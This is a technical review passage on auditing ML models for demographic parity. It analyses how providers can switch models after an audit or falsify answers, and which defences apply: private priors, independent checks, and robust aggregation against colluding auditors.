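Verma and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a simpler rule that favours querying applicants near the model's decision boundary. With logistic regression on COMPAS, they found that the company could shift the gap very little once the audit set had more than about 50 people, a small part of the dataset. Choosing people at random worked almost as well. Careful selection made a bigger difference with small neural networks on the Student Performance data.

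A provider limited to simple models therefore has little room to change its model after even a crude audit, as in the cut-off example. Carefully chosen queries help most when the auditor can ask only a few or when the model class is richer. We can conclude little about large modern models from either experiment, because nobody can search their version space in this way.

### Why protection costs more than estimation

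An auditor who cares only about the present model sometimes needs far fewer queries. In another example from Yan and Zhang, one group is always refused, the other contains n people on whom any pattern of decisions is possible, and the tolerated error is 1/4. If n is a million, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a random sample of 24 people from the second group is enough to estimate its approval rate to within 1/4 with 90% confidence. To protect the estimate against a later change of model, the auditor must reduce the diameter to 1/2 by querying half a million people.

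The difference comes from when the provider chooses its model. If the provider chooses it after learning who was in the sample, the sample is not random with respect to that model, just as when the provider sees the audit set in advance.

A deterministic auditor needs as many queries to estimate the present model's gap as to do so in a manipulation-proof way. Suppose the auditor's method always gives the right gap, to within ε, for every model in the class. If the provider switches to another model that gives the same answers, a repeat of the audit would use the same queries and produce the same estimate. Since the method is always right, that estimate must be right for the new model too. Any deterministic method that never fails is therefore manipulation-proof. In the example with a million people, such a method needs half a million queries even to estimate the present model's gap, because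 an auditor who has seen only refusals can't rule out approvals among everyone else. Random sampling needs fewer queries because it accepts a small risk of error, but it loses the protection against manipulation.

In some cases, an auditor can be certain of the result after relatively few queries. Yan and Zhang consider linear classifiers with d features, where the features of each group follow a normal distribution that the auditor knows. A group's approval rate then depends only on how far the group's average lies from the model's boundary, and on which side. The auditor can calculate this distance by finding where the boundary crosses each of d axes, using one binary search per axis. For 20 features and an error of 0.01, their procedure takes about 1,200 queries for both groups together. Random sampling at 95% confidence would take nearly 74,000 by the Hoeffding formula. The procedure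 is deterministic and always right, so it is also manipulation-proof.

However, the procedure submits queries that resemble no real loan applicant. Some boundaries cross an axis very far from the average, so it uses inputs more than 170,000 standard deviations away. A provider would recognise such a query at once, and software that checks its inputs might reject it. Restricting the auditor to plausible applicants would remove much of the advantage.

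### What the guarantee asks of the provider and the auditor

Manipulation-proofness can also block changes that a provider has good reasons to make. A lender may want to raise its cut-off in a recession, but after the ten-query audit it can't do so without contradicting an answer. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* criticises the condition as overly restrictive for this reason. It argues that the audit set grows to the size needed to reconstruct the model, so a provider that must keep all those answers can hardly change anything. The diameter may then be small simply because only one model still fits the answers.

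This accurately describes an audit by active learning, but it overstates the problem for the theory as a whole. The auditor can stop once the diameter is small enough. In the example where men and women alternate in the ranking, the auditor sends no queries and the lender may use any cut-off it likes. The restriction takes effect when changes to the model would also change the gap, which is when an auditor would want to know about them.

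In the alternative from *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, the provider announces the class of models it might move to, and the auditor identifies the models in that class whose gap matches the audited one. The provider no longer has to preserve individual answers, and the auditor doesn't need to know the class of the original model. Enforcement is harder, though, because the auditor has to estimate the gap again to check that a new model has the promised gap, whereas 50 queries are enough to detect a broken promise about 50 recorded answers.

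The theory also assumes that the provider answers honestly during the audit. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* reports a test of Yan and Zhang's method against a provider that sometimes gives false answers to hide a disparity. The estimate's error rose from 0.03 with honest answers to 0.05 when the provider falsified answers with a probability of up to 12%. The increase is modest, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, because a false answer can eliminate the provider's real model from the version space.

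The most demanding assumption is that the auditor knows the hypothesis class and that the provider stays within it. Ten answers determine all 1,000 of the cut-off lender's decisions only because its model must have a single cut-off. If the lender may add exceptions for particular applicants, the same ten answers determine only ten decisions, and the lender can still change the other 990. Between these extremes, Godinot and colleagues found in their 2024 experiments that providers have more room for manipulation under random audits when the class is more flexible.

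## Why flexible models defeat every choice of queries

Suppose the lender can decide every application individually, so that its hypothesis class contains every possible pattern of approvals and refusals. Godinot and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper that the auditor's choice of applicants then makes no difference. The diameter depends only on how much of each group the auditor has queried:

diameter = 2 − (audited share of group 1) − (audited share of group 2)

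The provider must keep its answers about the people in the audit set, but it can decide everyone else's application as it likes. It gets the largest possible gap by approving every unaudited man and refusing every unaudited woman, and the smallest by doing the reverse. Both patterns are in the class and agree with the record. The audited decisions are the same in both, so switching from the first pattern to the second lowers the men's approval rate by the unaudited share of men and raises the women's by the unaudited share of women. The gap therefore changes by the sum of those two shares.

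If an auditor queries five of 500 male applicants and five of 500 female applicants, the unaudited share of each group is 495/500, or 0.99, so the diameter is 1.98 out of a possible 2. An auditor who tolerates an error of 0.05 needs a diameter of at most 0.10, which requires querying 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

The split between the groups still matters, because a query in a small group covers a larger share of it. With 900 men and 100 women, 100 queries in proportion to group size leave a diameter of 1.8, while using all 100 on the women leaves a diameter of 1.0. But an auditor who queried only the women would learn nothing about how many men the lender approves. Once the auditor has chosen the split, picking people at random within each group is as good as any other method, including one that adapts to the answers.

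A random sample can still measure the model the provider is running now. With 10,000 people in each group, the 1,476 random queries per group from the earlier calculation estimate the gap to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, but they leave a diameter of 1.70. If the sample shows equal approval rates, the provider can later change the model to produce a gap of 0.85 in either direction without contradicting any of its answers.

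The theorem applies equally to an auditor who doesn't know the hypothesis class and so has to allow for every pattern.

### A lender with a limited list of exceptions

No real model can produce every pattern on every input, so Godinot and colleagues next studied a toy model with limited memory, which they call a dictionary. It stores answers for up to m inputs and gives a default answer to all others. For example, a lender could refuse everyone except the people on a list of up to m names.

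The auditor can now gain something by choosing well. Every approval that the auditor finds takes up a place on the list that the lender can't reuse. A refusal takes up nothing, because refusal is the default. If the lender has m′ places left after the audit, the diameter is

min(u₁, m′)/n₁ + min(u₂, m′)/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and u₁ and u₂ are the numbers of unaudited people in them. Once m′ is at least as large as both u₁ and u₂, the lender has room for everyone it might want to approve. The limit on memory then stops mattering, and the formula gives the same answer as the one for unlimited models.

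Godinot and colleagues calculated the diameter for 1,000 inputs, 300 in one group and 700 in the other. When the list could hold 500 names and the audit covered 300 people, even the best audit set barely brought the diameter down to 1. The advantage of the best set over a random one shrank as the list's capacity grew. With 100 queries, it disappeared once the list could hold more than about 700 names.

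These figures seem to assume that the auditor samples the two groups in proportion to their size. The formula gives a diameter of at most 500/700, or about 0.71, if the auditor uses all 300 queries on the smaller group, so how the queries are split can matter a good deal here too. Even so, a model with limited flexibility can evade a small audit if it has enough spare capacity to treat the remaining people however the provider chooses.

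### Flexibility in ordinary models

Godinot and colleagues tested four families of ordinary models to see where they fall between a single cut-off and an unlimited list. The families were linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They tried 500 settings in all, such as different limits on the depth of a tree, and treated each setting as a separate hypothesis class. The datasets were StudentPerf, with 395 students, COMPAS, with 6,172 defendants, and AdultIncome, with 22,268 people whose incomes the models classified as above or below $50,000.

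They measured the capacity and manipulability of each setting. Capacity is based on a standard quantity called Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in the class can reproduce random labels on a set of inputs. A class scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it can reproduce any labels. Manipulability is the average diameter left by random audits of a tenth of the dataset.

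Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets. On StudentPerf and AdultIncome, the most flexible settings came close to the theoretical ceiling, which is 1.8 when the auditor has queried a tenth of each group. The effect was much weaker on COMPAS, where no setting had a capacity above 0.2, possibly because even the most flexible model must treat defendants with identical recorded features alike. Changing the size of the audit set did not substantially alter the ranking of the settings.

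The settings a provider would choose for accuracy were much easier to audit. On COMPAS and AdultIncome, the setting that predicted best on unseen data had near-zero manipulability in every family. The results for StudentPerf were mixed, probably because even a modest model can fit 395 students closely. An honest provider that tunes its model in the usual way may therefore have one that leaves little room for a switch.

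A dishonest provider could pick a more flexible model class before the audit begins. Godinot and colleagues estimated how much accuracy this would sacrifice by comparing the best model in the most accurate class with the best model in the most manipulable one. The difference was under 1% in every case except trees and linear models on StudentPerf. They conclude that a provider with large models can always game an audit without losing much accuracy.

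The experiment shows only that a provider can, without giving up much, choose a class that would allow a switch. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the model that the provider switches to. The diameter comes from the most extreme models that fit the record, and on AdultIncome one of those would predict a high income for nearly everyone in one group and nearly no one in the other. Few businesses could use such a model. These experiments leave open the more practical question of how far a provider could move the gap while keeping its predictions good.

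### Large models that overfit harmlessly

Godinot and colleagues also tried to extend their theorem to the large models that companies use. Such models can often fit their training data perfectly, errors included, and still predict well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Formally, a class of models has this property if, for any set of answers on the audit set, it contains a model that gives those answers and follows a chosen rule on all but a share ε of the other inputs. The proof needs this property for two rules, "approve the men and refuse the women" and its opposite.

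Write a₁ and a₂ for the audited shares of the two groups, and a for the audited share of the whole population. The paper's Corollary 1 then gives a lower bound:

diameter ≥ a₁ + a₂ − 2a − 2ε(1 − a)

If the auditor samples both groups in proportion to their size, a₁ and a₂ both equal a. The first three terms cancel, leaving −2ε(1 − a), which is at most zero. A diameter can't be negative, so the bound is uninformative. The same happens whenever the groups are equal in size, however the auditor samples them, because a is then the average of a₁ and a₂. The bound can be positive only if the groups differ in size and the auditor covers a larger share of the smaller one.

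The corollary therefore does not establish the paper's claim that no audit of today's large models can be more efficient than random sampling. Even a positive bound would not have been enough, because it would show only that every audit leaves some room for manipulation, not that a random audit leaves as little as any other.

The result is weak because Godinot and colleagues drop the factors that account for group sizes at one step of the proof. Keeping them gives a much stronger result from the same assumption. Suppose ε is 0.1 in the example with 500 people and five queries in each group. The class then contains a model that keeps all ten recorded answers and, among the other 990 people, approves the men and refuses the women with 99 exceptions. Each exception reduces the gap by 1/500, so this model's gap is at most 0.198 below the largest possible. The same reasoning applies at the other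 extreme, so the diameter is at least 1.98 − 0.396, or about 1.58.

Any audit with five queries per group leaves at least 1.58 here, and a random one leaves at most 1.98. Choosing queries carefully could therefore lower this figure by at most 0.40, which is far too little to protect the estimate. The bound weakens if one group is small, because the exceptions might all fall in that group, where each has a larger effect.

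Real models may not meet this assumption. The evidence for benign overfitting comes mainly from models that predict the labels they were trained for, such as whether a borrower repays, but the proof requires a model that sorts people by sex while fitting the audit answers exactly. Such a model is easy to imagine if the application form states the applicant's sex, but harder to imagine if the model has to infer it from weak clues.

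### How much a provider can add to the gap

The diameter describes the whole range of gaps open to the provider. Verma and colleagues ask a more direct question, which is how much a provider can add to the gap that its model had at the time of the audit. For a provider that can produce any pattern of decisions, they prove that

added gap ≥ (N − B)/s_max

or zero if B is larger than N. Here B is the number of people the auditor can query, and s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the provider could reverse to widen the gap, namely everyone it refuses in the favoured group and everyone it approves in the other.

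Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and approves 600 of the men and 500 of the women. The gap in approval rates is 0.10. The lender could widen it by approving any of the 400 men it now refuses or refusing any of the 500 women it now approves, so N is 900. An auditor with 300 queries can protect at most 300 of these 900 decisions. The lender can reverse the other 600 after the audit. Each reversal adds 1/1,000 to the gap, so the gap grows by (900 − 300)/1,000, or 0.60, to 0.70.

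This calculation favors the auditor because it assumes that every query is about one of the 900 people. An auditor who picks 300 of the 2,000 applicants at random will query about 135 of the 900, and the lender can then widen the gap to about 0.87.

The formula also covers only a widening of the existing gap. Verma and colleagues measure the gap by its absolute size, so a lender could also widen it by turning a bias towards men into a bias towards women. If the auditor spent all 300 queries on the 900 people above, the lender could refuse every man and approve every woman without contradicting any answer. The best defence is to divide the queries equally between decisions that could widen the gap and decisions that could reverse it, but this still allows a gap of 0.85. The bound is therefore still correct as a minimum but, contrary to what Verma and colleagues say, it isn't exact for groups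 of equal size.

They also study an auditor whose audit set must reflect the model's real gap to within a tolerance α. This is a natural requirement, since a certificate based on unrepresentative people would be misleading, but it prevents the auditor from concentrating on the decisions that the provider would most like to change. If the audit set also has equal numbers from both groups, and the groups themselves are equal in size, the minimum added gap becomes

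(N − (B/2)(1 + t))/s

where s is the size of each group and t is the original gap plus α. With a tolerance of 0.05, t is 0.15, and the minimum in the example rises from 0.60 to about 0.73.

Verma and colleagues also tested German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. Across their experiments, the largest increases they could find were consistently smaller than the theoretical minimum. This is possible because the minimum applies to a provider that can choose any pattern, and logistic regression and small neural networks can't produce every pattern. The formula therefore greatly overstates the danger for a company known to use logistic regression.

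The gap at the time of the audit also mattered more in the experiments than in the theory. An unrestricted lender with equal groups can reach the same final gap, 1 − B/s, whatever its gap at the audit. In the experiments, models that were more biased at the audit could generally become more biased afterwards. Recorded answers from a fair model therefore somewhat limit a provider that can't decide each applicant's answer separately.

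### Updates that preserve the gap

When the provider announces the class of models it might move to, as in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, the weak version of the auditor's task is to find one model in that class that preserves the audited gap, and the strong version is to find all of them, so that the provider knows its full range of choices.

Flexibility also makes auditing harder even when nobody cheats. A very flexible class contains models that have the right gap on the auditor's sample and a quite different one elsewhere. An auditor who picks a model because it fits the sample can easily pick one of these by mistake.

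In learning theory, the VC dimension measures this kind of flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which a class of models can produce every possible pattern of answers. The paper introduces a variant, the SP dimension, that counts only patterns that differ in how they treat the two groups. For classifiers that separate people with a straight line on a chart of two features, the SP dimension counts five patterns on three people instead of eight. It is never larger than the VC dimension, and the weak task needs a number of samples at least of order SP/ε². With an SP dimension of one million and an error ε of 0.05, this lower bound is on the order of 400 million samples.

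The paper also proves that classes with infinite VC dimension are not auditable in either version. Real neural networks have finitely many parameters and a finite VC dimension, so the result doesn't rule out auditing them, but an audit can still require an impractically large sample.

In the experiments, a provider with a logistic regression model wants to replace it with a neural network or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With 1,000 samples, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on Student Performance. The auditor examined a fixed number of models drawn from the new class, since examining all of them is infeasible. These results are encouraging for a provider that submits a list of candidate models for approval, but they are weaker evidence about one that may choose any model in the class.

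A single replacement model is much easier to check if the provider finalizes it before the auditor draws a new random sample. The usual 1,476 queries per group are then enough for an error of 0.05, whatever class the model comes from. The huge query counts arise because the auditor wants to use one sample to check many possible models at once.

### Would more access help?

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much such access helps in three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a neural network to act as the auditor and varied its number of queries, its size, and how much of the audited model it could see. Access ranged from the final answer alone, to the numerical score behind it, to the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations.

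Access to the model's internals did little to improve estimates of the demographic parity gap. Across 1,650 small classifiers, it reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. This fits the theory, because the gap depends only on the model's decisions and the auditor's main difficulty is seeing too few of them.

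The second audit looked for false answers. The provider sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the decision flipped but the model's score stayed about as confident. With only the final answers, the auditor did no better than guessing, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, and neither more queries nor a larger network helped. Averaged over the different budgets, access to the model's numerical score raised the auditor's result by 0.08, and access to the hidden layers nearest the output and nearest the input raised it by another 0.06 and 0.05. The total was still only about 0.69, too low for reliable detection.

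In the third audit, auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors with access to a single hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by those with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and averaged 0.67 on other kinds. An access rule based on one test may therefore give false confidence about another.

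Goyal and colleagues did not test a provider that changes its model after the audit, and access to the model's internals would not by itself prevent such a change. An auditor could inspect every weight and learn nothing about the model that the provider installs the next day. A commitment to the weights addresses this problem directly.

### Is the provider bound only by its old answers?

The calculations of diameter and added gap all assume that the old audit set is the only constraint on the new model. This is a worst-case assumption, and the impossibility result depends heavily on it. Flexible models defeat every choice of queries only if the provider can learn the queries before it chooses its final model.

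Fresh queries that the provider can't anticipate or recognise remove the provider's advantage. Suppose the lender above has secretly raised its gap from 0.10 to 0.70. A new random sample of 60 men and 60 women gives the gap to within 0.25 at 95% confidence, which is enough to distinguish 0.10 from 0.70. The model's flexibility doesn't matter, because the lender chose the model before the auditor drew the sample. The large manipulations in the theorems need the fewest fresh queries to detect. The lender can still evade the check by answering falsely or by changing the model again afterwards, so the auditor would have to repeat it.

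In another respect the assumption is too optimistic, since real providers often don't preserve even the old answers. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models from five providers to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. A year after the September 2025 test, providers had retired two of the four models tested then and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used to access it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly as before.

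Facchini presents these as ordinary product changes and gives no evidence that any provider was evading an audit, but the practical effect is similar. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can rely on a bias audit for up to a year, while the notice periods Facchini found for model changes ranged from zero to six months. An auditor would have caught changes like these, which the theory treats as the easy case, just by repeating the old queries.

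A provider could also promise in advance where an update will change the model's behaviour. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that the developer publish a cryptographic fingerprint of this declared scope before training begins, so that nobody can change it to suit the result. After training, the old and new models both answer fresh inputs, and every changed decision outside the scope counts against the update. Because the check only compares the two models, it needs no correct answers and constrains the new model even on inputs that no earlier audit contained.

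When Usama and Qadir used ordinary updates to train language models for a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared scope. Training the new model to imitate the old one on other inputs helped considerably. They could then certify, with a few hundred to a few thousand samples, that at most 5% of decisions outside the scope had changed.

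For a fairness audit, 5% may still be too much. If men and women are equally numerous, changes to 5% of all decisions can move the gap by as much as 0.10, and changes within the declared scope can move it further. The method also assumes that whoever runs the comparison has both models and reports their answers honestly, which an outside auditor could not take for granted. Usama and Qadir could not certify any update for open-ended conversation. Grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies, so comparing old and new replies can't separate the effects of an update from this variation.

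## Using independent knowledge to detect false answers

The results on choosing queries assume that the provider answers truthfully and changes its model later. A provider can also keep its model unchanged and lie to the auditor, and sending more queries won't expose the lies. The auditor needs to compare the answers with information from a source the provider doesn't control.

### Fair answers that are also plausible

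Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) assume that the auditor can use what it knows about the task to describe a set of models it would expect, called the auditor's prior. The auditor tests whether the answers meet the fairness standard and whether they could have come from a model in the prior. Answers that look fair but match no model in the prior suggest that the provider has falsified them.

They assume that the prior contains the provider's real model, so the auditor never accuses an honest provider. They also assume that it contains at least one fair model, because otherwise the auditor could declare the provider unfair without sending any queries.

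A prior is therefore useless to the auditor if the provider knows it. The provider also knows the fairness test, so it can look for a model that belongs to the prior and passes the test. The second assumption guarantees that such a model exists. If the provider answers every query as that model would, it passes both the fairness test and the check against the prior, no matter how its real model treats users. This holds for any kind of prior knowledge and any number of queries.

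Suppose a panel of independent loan officers has judged the 400 applications in the regulator's audit set. The lender must change ten answers to reduce its gap from 0.15 to the permitted 0.10. Its true decisions differ from the panel's on 60 applications, and 15 of these are from women whom the panel would approve and the lender refuses. If the lender knew the panel's judgements, it could tell the regulator that it approves ten of these women. The gap would fall to 0.10 and the disagreements with the panel would fall from 60 to 50, so the false answers would look more accurate than the true ones.

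Public benchmark datasets and published models therefore protect poorly against a lying provider. The hypothesis class in Yan and Zhang's theory has the same weakness, because the provider declares the class to the auditor and can then give the answers that a fair model in it would give. The auditor has to keep its knowledge private, although Godinot and colleagues relax this requirement in their 2026 paper by hiding the queries instead.

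### A private set of correct answers

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study one kind of prior in detail, a labelled dataset of inputs for which the auditor has collected the correct answers itself. They count a model as plausible if its error rate on this dataset is below a threshold τ.

A provider that can't see the labels has to guess which false answers will look plausible. Its best guide is its own model, which it trained on similar data. The paper therefore assumes that the provider changes as few of its true answers as it can while still passing the fairness test, in the hope that its error rate stays below τ.

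If the regulator sets τ at 20%, the lender must disagree with the panel on fewer than 80 of the 400 applications. Its true decisions differ from the panel's on 60. Changing ten answers raises this to 70 at most, so the lender passes both tests. A lender with a gap of 0.35 would have to change 50 answers, which could raise the disagreements to 110. The regulator would probably catch this lender, but could miss it if enough of the changed answers match the panel's.

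The margin between the first lender's true error rate and the threshold lets it falsify some answers without being detected. With groups of equal size, changing 1% of the answers moves the gap by 0.02, so a lender whose error rate is five percentage points below the threshold can hide a gap of nearly 0.10. A larger audit set gives a more precise estimate of the error rate but does not change this margin. Lowering the threshold τ reduces the margin, but risks accusing an honest lender with a mediocre model.

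Unlike measuring the demographic parity gap, this test requires correct answers. These are fairly easy to collect for some tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a smiling person. For loans, the regulator would have to rely on incomplete repayment records or on a panel that might share the lender's prejudices.

### The geometry of the detection rate

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate how often this test would catch a lying provider. They treat a set of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. All the plausible sets of answers lie within a ball of radius τ centred on the correct labels. To keep the geometry simple, they let answers take values between yes and no, and define "fair" as a gap of exactly zero. The fair sets of answers then form a plane at a distance δ from the centre of the ball.

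The provider's true answers are a point in the ball. To look fair, the provider moves this point to the plane by the shortest route. The auditor detects the lie if the point lands outside the disc where the plane cuts the ball. The provider avoids detection if its true answers lie directly above or below this disc, and these positions form a cylinder through the ball. The auditor doesn't know where in the ball the true answers are, so the theorem assumes that every position is equally likely. The detection rate is then the share of the ball's volume that lies outside the cylinder.

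With three queries, the detection rate is the fraction of a ball of radius τ that remains after drilling a round hole through its centre. By a classical result, the remaining ring has the same volume as a ball whose diameter is the length of the hole. The hole is 2δ long, so the detection rate is (δ/τ)³. If δ is half of τ, the auditor catches one lying provider in eight.

If δ is zero, the correct labels are themselves fair. The disc is as wide as the ball, every shortest route ends inside it, and the auditor never detects a lie. If δ equals τ, the plane only touches the ball and detection is certain. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude from this that an auditor can guarantee detection of manipulation by lowering the threshold to δ. But no fair set of answers is plausible at that threshold, so the auditor would also accuse every provider whose model is fair.

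In this theory, detection improves sharply with more queries. When δ is half of τ, the same geometry gives a detection rate of 56% with ten queries and more than 99.9% with 100. These rates are too optimistic, because the assumption of equal likelihood becomes unrealistic in many dimensions. More than 99% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies in the outer 5% of its radius, so the theorem treats nearly every honest provider's model as barely plausible, and even a small change to its answers would be detected. A company that has tried to build an accurate model is likely to be much further inside the ball, where it could alter its answers more without being detected.

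### How much unfairness the simulated providers could hide

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also simulated audits on two datasets. The first, ACSEmployment, comes from US Census data. They used the 2018 records for Minnesota to train logistic regression and gradient-boosted tree models to predict whether people aged 16 to 90 had a job, and compared people recorded only as white with everyone else. The second, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. They used it to train a small neural network to recognise attributes such as smiling, and compared men with women.

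The simulated provider produces its false answers with adapted versions of four published methods for making models fairer. Finding the best false answers is the same mathematical problem as repairing an unfair model with as few changes as possible, except that the provider changes only its answers to the auditor. The provider receives the whole audit set at once and recognises every query, which is the worst case for the auditor.

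When the auditor applied no plausibility threshold, the provider could typically reduce its measured gap by 0.10 to 0.20. With nearly all the methods, it could hide the original unfairness completely.

The researchers then measured how much unfairness the provider could hide without crossing the threshold, using audit sets of 100 to 5,000 inputs. For smile recognition, this amount fell towards zero as the audit set grew. Smiles are easy to recognise, so all competent models have similar error rates and the auditor can set a tight threshold. In the other three cases (another CelebA attribute and the two employment models), the provider could still hide some unfairness even in the largest audits.

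The threshold in these simulations was the error rate of the most accurate model trained for the same task, so an honest provider with a less accurate model would fail the test. The honest models' true error rates ranged from about 10% to 20%, depending on the task and the type of model. A regulator that wanted to avoid accusing honest providers would need a looser threshold, and lying providers could then hide more than they did in the simulations.

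The results don't put a limit on what a real provider could hide, because it might find a better strategy than the four the researchers adapted. A provider that failed to recognise some of the queries would be able to hide less. The simulations also can't show how often an honest provider would fail the test, because the simulated provider trained its model on data much like the auditor's. A real lender may serve an unusual population or have information about applicants that the panel lacks.

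An honest lender may also have deliberately closed the gap in its model. If it started from the same biased model as a dishonest lender, its real answers could be identical to the ones the dishonest lender invents for the regulator. If the panel's own judgements favour men, both lenders will look implausible, and the regulator cannot tell them apart by their answers. Failing the plausibility test is therefore a reason to investigate a company, but on its own it would be weak evidence for a penalty.

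### Comparing answers from two sources

An auditor does not need to judge what a plausible model looks like if it has another way to see the provider's real decisions. For example, it might compare answers from the public website with those from the official audit interface. Comparisons of this kind exposed Volkswagen's software and the error in the data Facebook gave researchers.

If the two sources should agree exactly, the regulator can detect false answers by checking only a fraction of them. Suppose the lender falsifies ten of its 400 answers, and the regulator checks 100 at random by having people submit the same applications as ordinary customers. The regulator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer. With 40 checks, the chance is about 66%.

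However, the sources often disagree for innocent reasons. A website may personalise its results, or the provider may update its model between the two queries. Suppose an honest lender's answers would differ on 5% of applications. Even a regulator that checked all 400 would expect 20 differences from an honest lender and 29 from one that falsified ten answers. An honest lender would produce 29 or more by chance about 3% of the time, so the regulator could suspect a lender with 29 differences but not be sure it had falsified any answers.

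Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) concluded that the method depends on how well the auditor can predict the agreement between its two sources. An auditor who can predict it well will detect manipulation easily, but could also measure the gap from the other source without using the official interface. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely on the interface and has no defence against false answers.

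The official interface is still useful in the first case because it is convenient. A regulator might send thousands of queries through it and check a small share of them elsewhere. Each check takes effort away from estimating the gap, and the 2023 paper simulates different ways of dividing effort between the two tasks. For lending, using the second source would be particularly laborious, since each check needs a believable applicant. EU market surveillance authorities can obtain samples under a cover identity, which might help.

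### Checking a sample against the full records

Sometimes the provider gives the auditor a sample of its past decisions instead of answering queries. It can then mislead the auditor without falsifying any records, by choosing which ones to submit. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a supervisory authority that can demand the full dataset would notice this selection.

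In Lafargue and colleagues' model, the company looks for the smallest distortion of its data that raises the ratio of approval rates to a required level, such as the 80% of the four-fifths rule. The authority draws many random samples of the same size from the full dataset and measures how much each one differs from it. If the company's sample differs more than 95% of the random ones do, the authority rejects it. Lafargue and colleagues tried several measures of distance and counted a sample as manipulated if it failed any test, but some manipulated samples passed them all.

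For example, suppose the lender has records of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with approval rates of 0.60 and 0.45, a ratio of 0.75. It submits 1,000 of each, chosen so that the rates are 0.583 and 0.467, which gives a ratio of 0.80. Both rates are within 0.02 of the true ones, and roughly a quarter of random samples would differ from them by at least this much. If the records and the sample were both ten times as large, the same distortion would be far outside the normal range. Large samples are therefore a good defence against a company that only slightly violates the limit.

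An authority with the full dataset could calculate the ratio from it. The purpose of testing the sample is to establish whether the company misled its auditor, since in this framework the company is liable for an unrepresentative sample as well as for an unfair model. Both checks fail if the company has also falsified the full records.

### When some of the auditors side with the provider

Independent knowledge is often scattered across organizations. A hospital has realistic patient records and an employer has job applications, but neither has enough to represent everyone a model serves, so they could audit the model together. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) found that collaboration generally makes audits more accurate, although extensive coordination of the queries often reduces accuracy as the number of auditors grows.

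When auditors collaborate, a dishonest provider can recruit one of them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol called AUDITOPUS, designed to limit the damage. Auditors keep their sensitive queries private and share only four counts: how many people they asked about in each of two groups, and how many in each group received a positive decision. Adding up everyone's counts gives the same gap between the groups as if one auditor had sent all the queries.

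Nobody can check another auditor's counts, and in a single exchange nothing limits their size. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, the true gap was -0.23, and the model passed if the measured gap was between -0.05 and 0.05. Two dishonest auditors were enough to make it pass. Discarding unusual reports is a poor remedy because honest auditors with unusual data send them too. When the researchers divided the data very unevenly among 20 honest auditors, the middle 90% of their individual estimates covered a range of 1.81 out of a possible 2.

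AUDITOPUS therefore compares each auditor's reports only with that auditor's earlier reports. In the experiments, each auditor could report 300 queries per round for up to 150 rounds. An honest auditor draws its queries at random from a fixed collection, so its figures should stay roughly constant. The simulated dishonest auditor invents counts that bring the combined gap as close to zero as possible, and it has to keep adjusting them as honest results arrive.

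In each round, the protocol compares three figures with the auditor's own history: the share of its queries that concern the first group, and the rate of positive decisions in each group. It takes the largest deviation, S, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8, and multiplies the new counts by 1/(1 + S)². A report that is one standard deviation off gets a weight of 1/4, and one that is eight or more off gets 1/81. Later good behaviour can't restore the weight of an earlier report.

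The main experiments audited Llama 3.1 8B, a language model used to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Each audit had 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 dishonest ones. The table gives the share of audits in which the model was wrongly declared fair. The median and the trimmed mean are standard ways to combine reports while limiting the influence of extreme values.

| True gap | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
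|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.272 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| -0.148 | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| -0.063 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |

Over all three cases, AUDITOPUS reduced wrong verdicts from 97% to 3%. It also reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 78%, from 0.158 to 0.034. The error was 0.135 with the median and 0.090 with the trimmed mean. Audits of the model with the smallest gap were the hardest to protect because that model was already close to passing. With 19 dishonest auditors, it passed in 20% of the audits, even though the average error stayed below 0.008.

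These results depend on how the dishonest auditors behave. In the simulations, they don't cooperate with one another, and they can be detected because they constantly adjust their figures. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent attacker can evade such checks, but argue that it could not then respond to the honest auditors. This is not very reassuring, because a provider can measure its own model's gap and tell a dishonest auditor in advance what to counteract.

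The weighting rule would even favour a consistent liar. Honest figures vary by chance, and the largest of three deviations is typically a little over one standard deviation, so an honest report gets about a fifth of full weight. Invented figures that hardly varied would get nearly full weight. The reported error reductions are therefore good evidence that the method works against the attack the researchers simulated, but a poor guide to what a patient accomplice could do.

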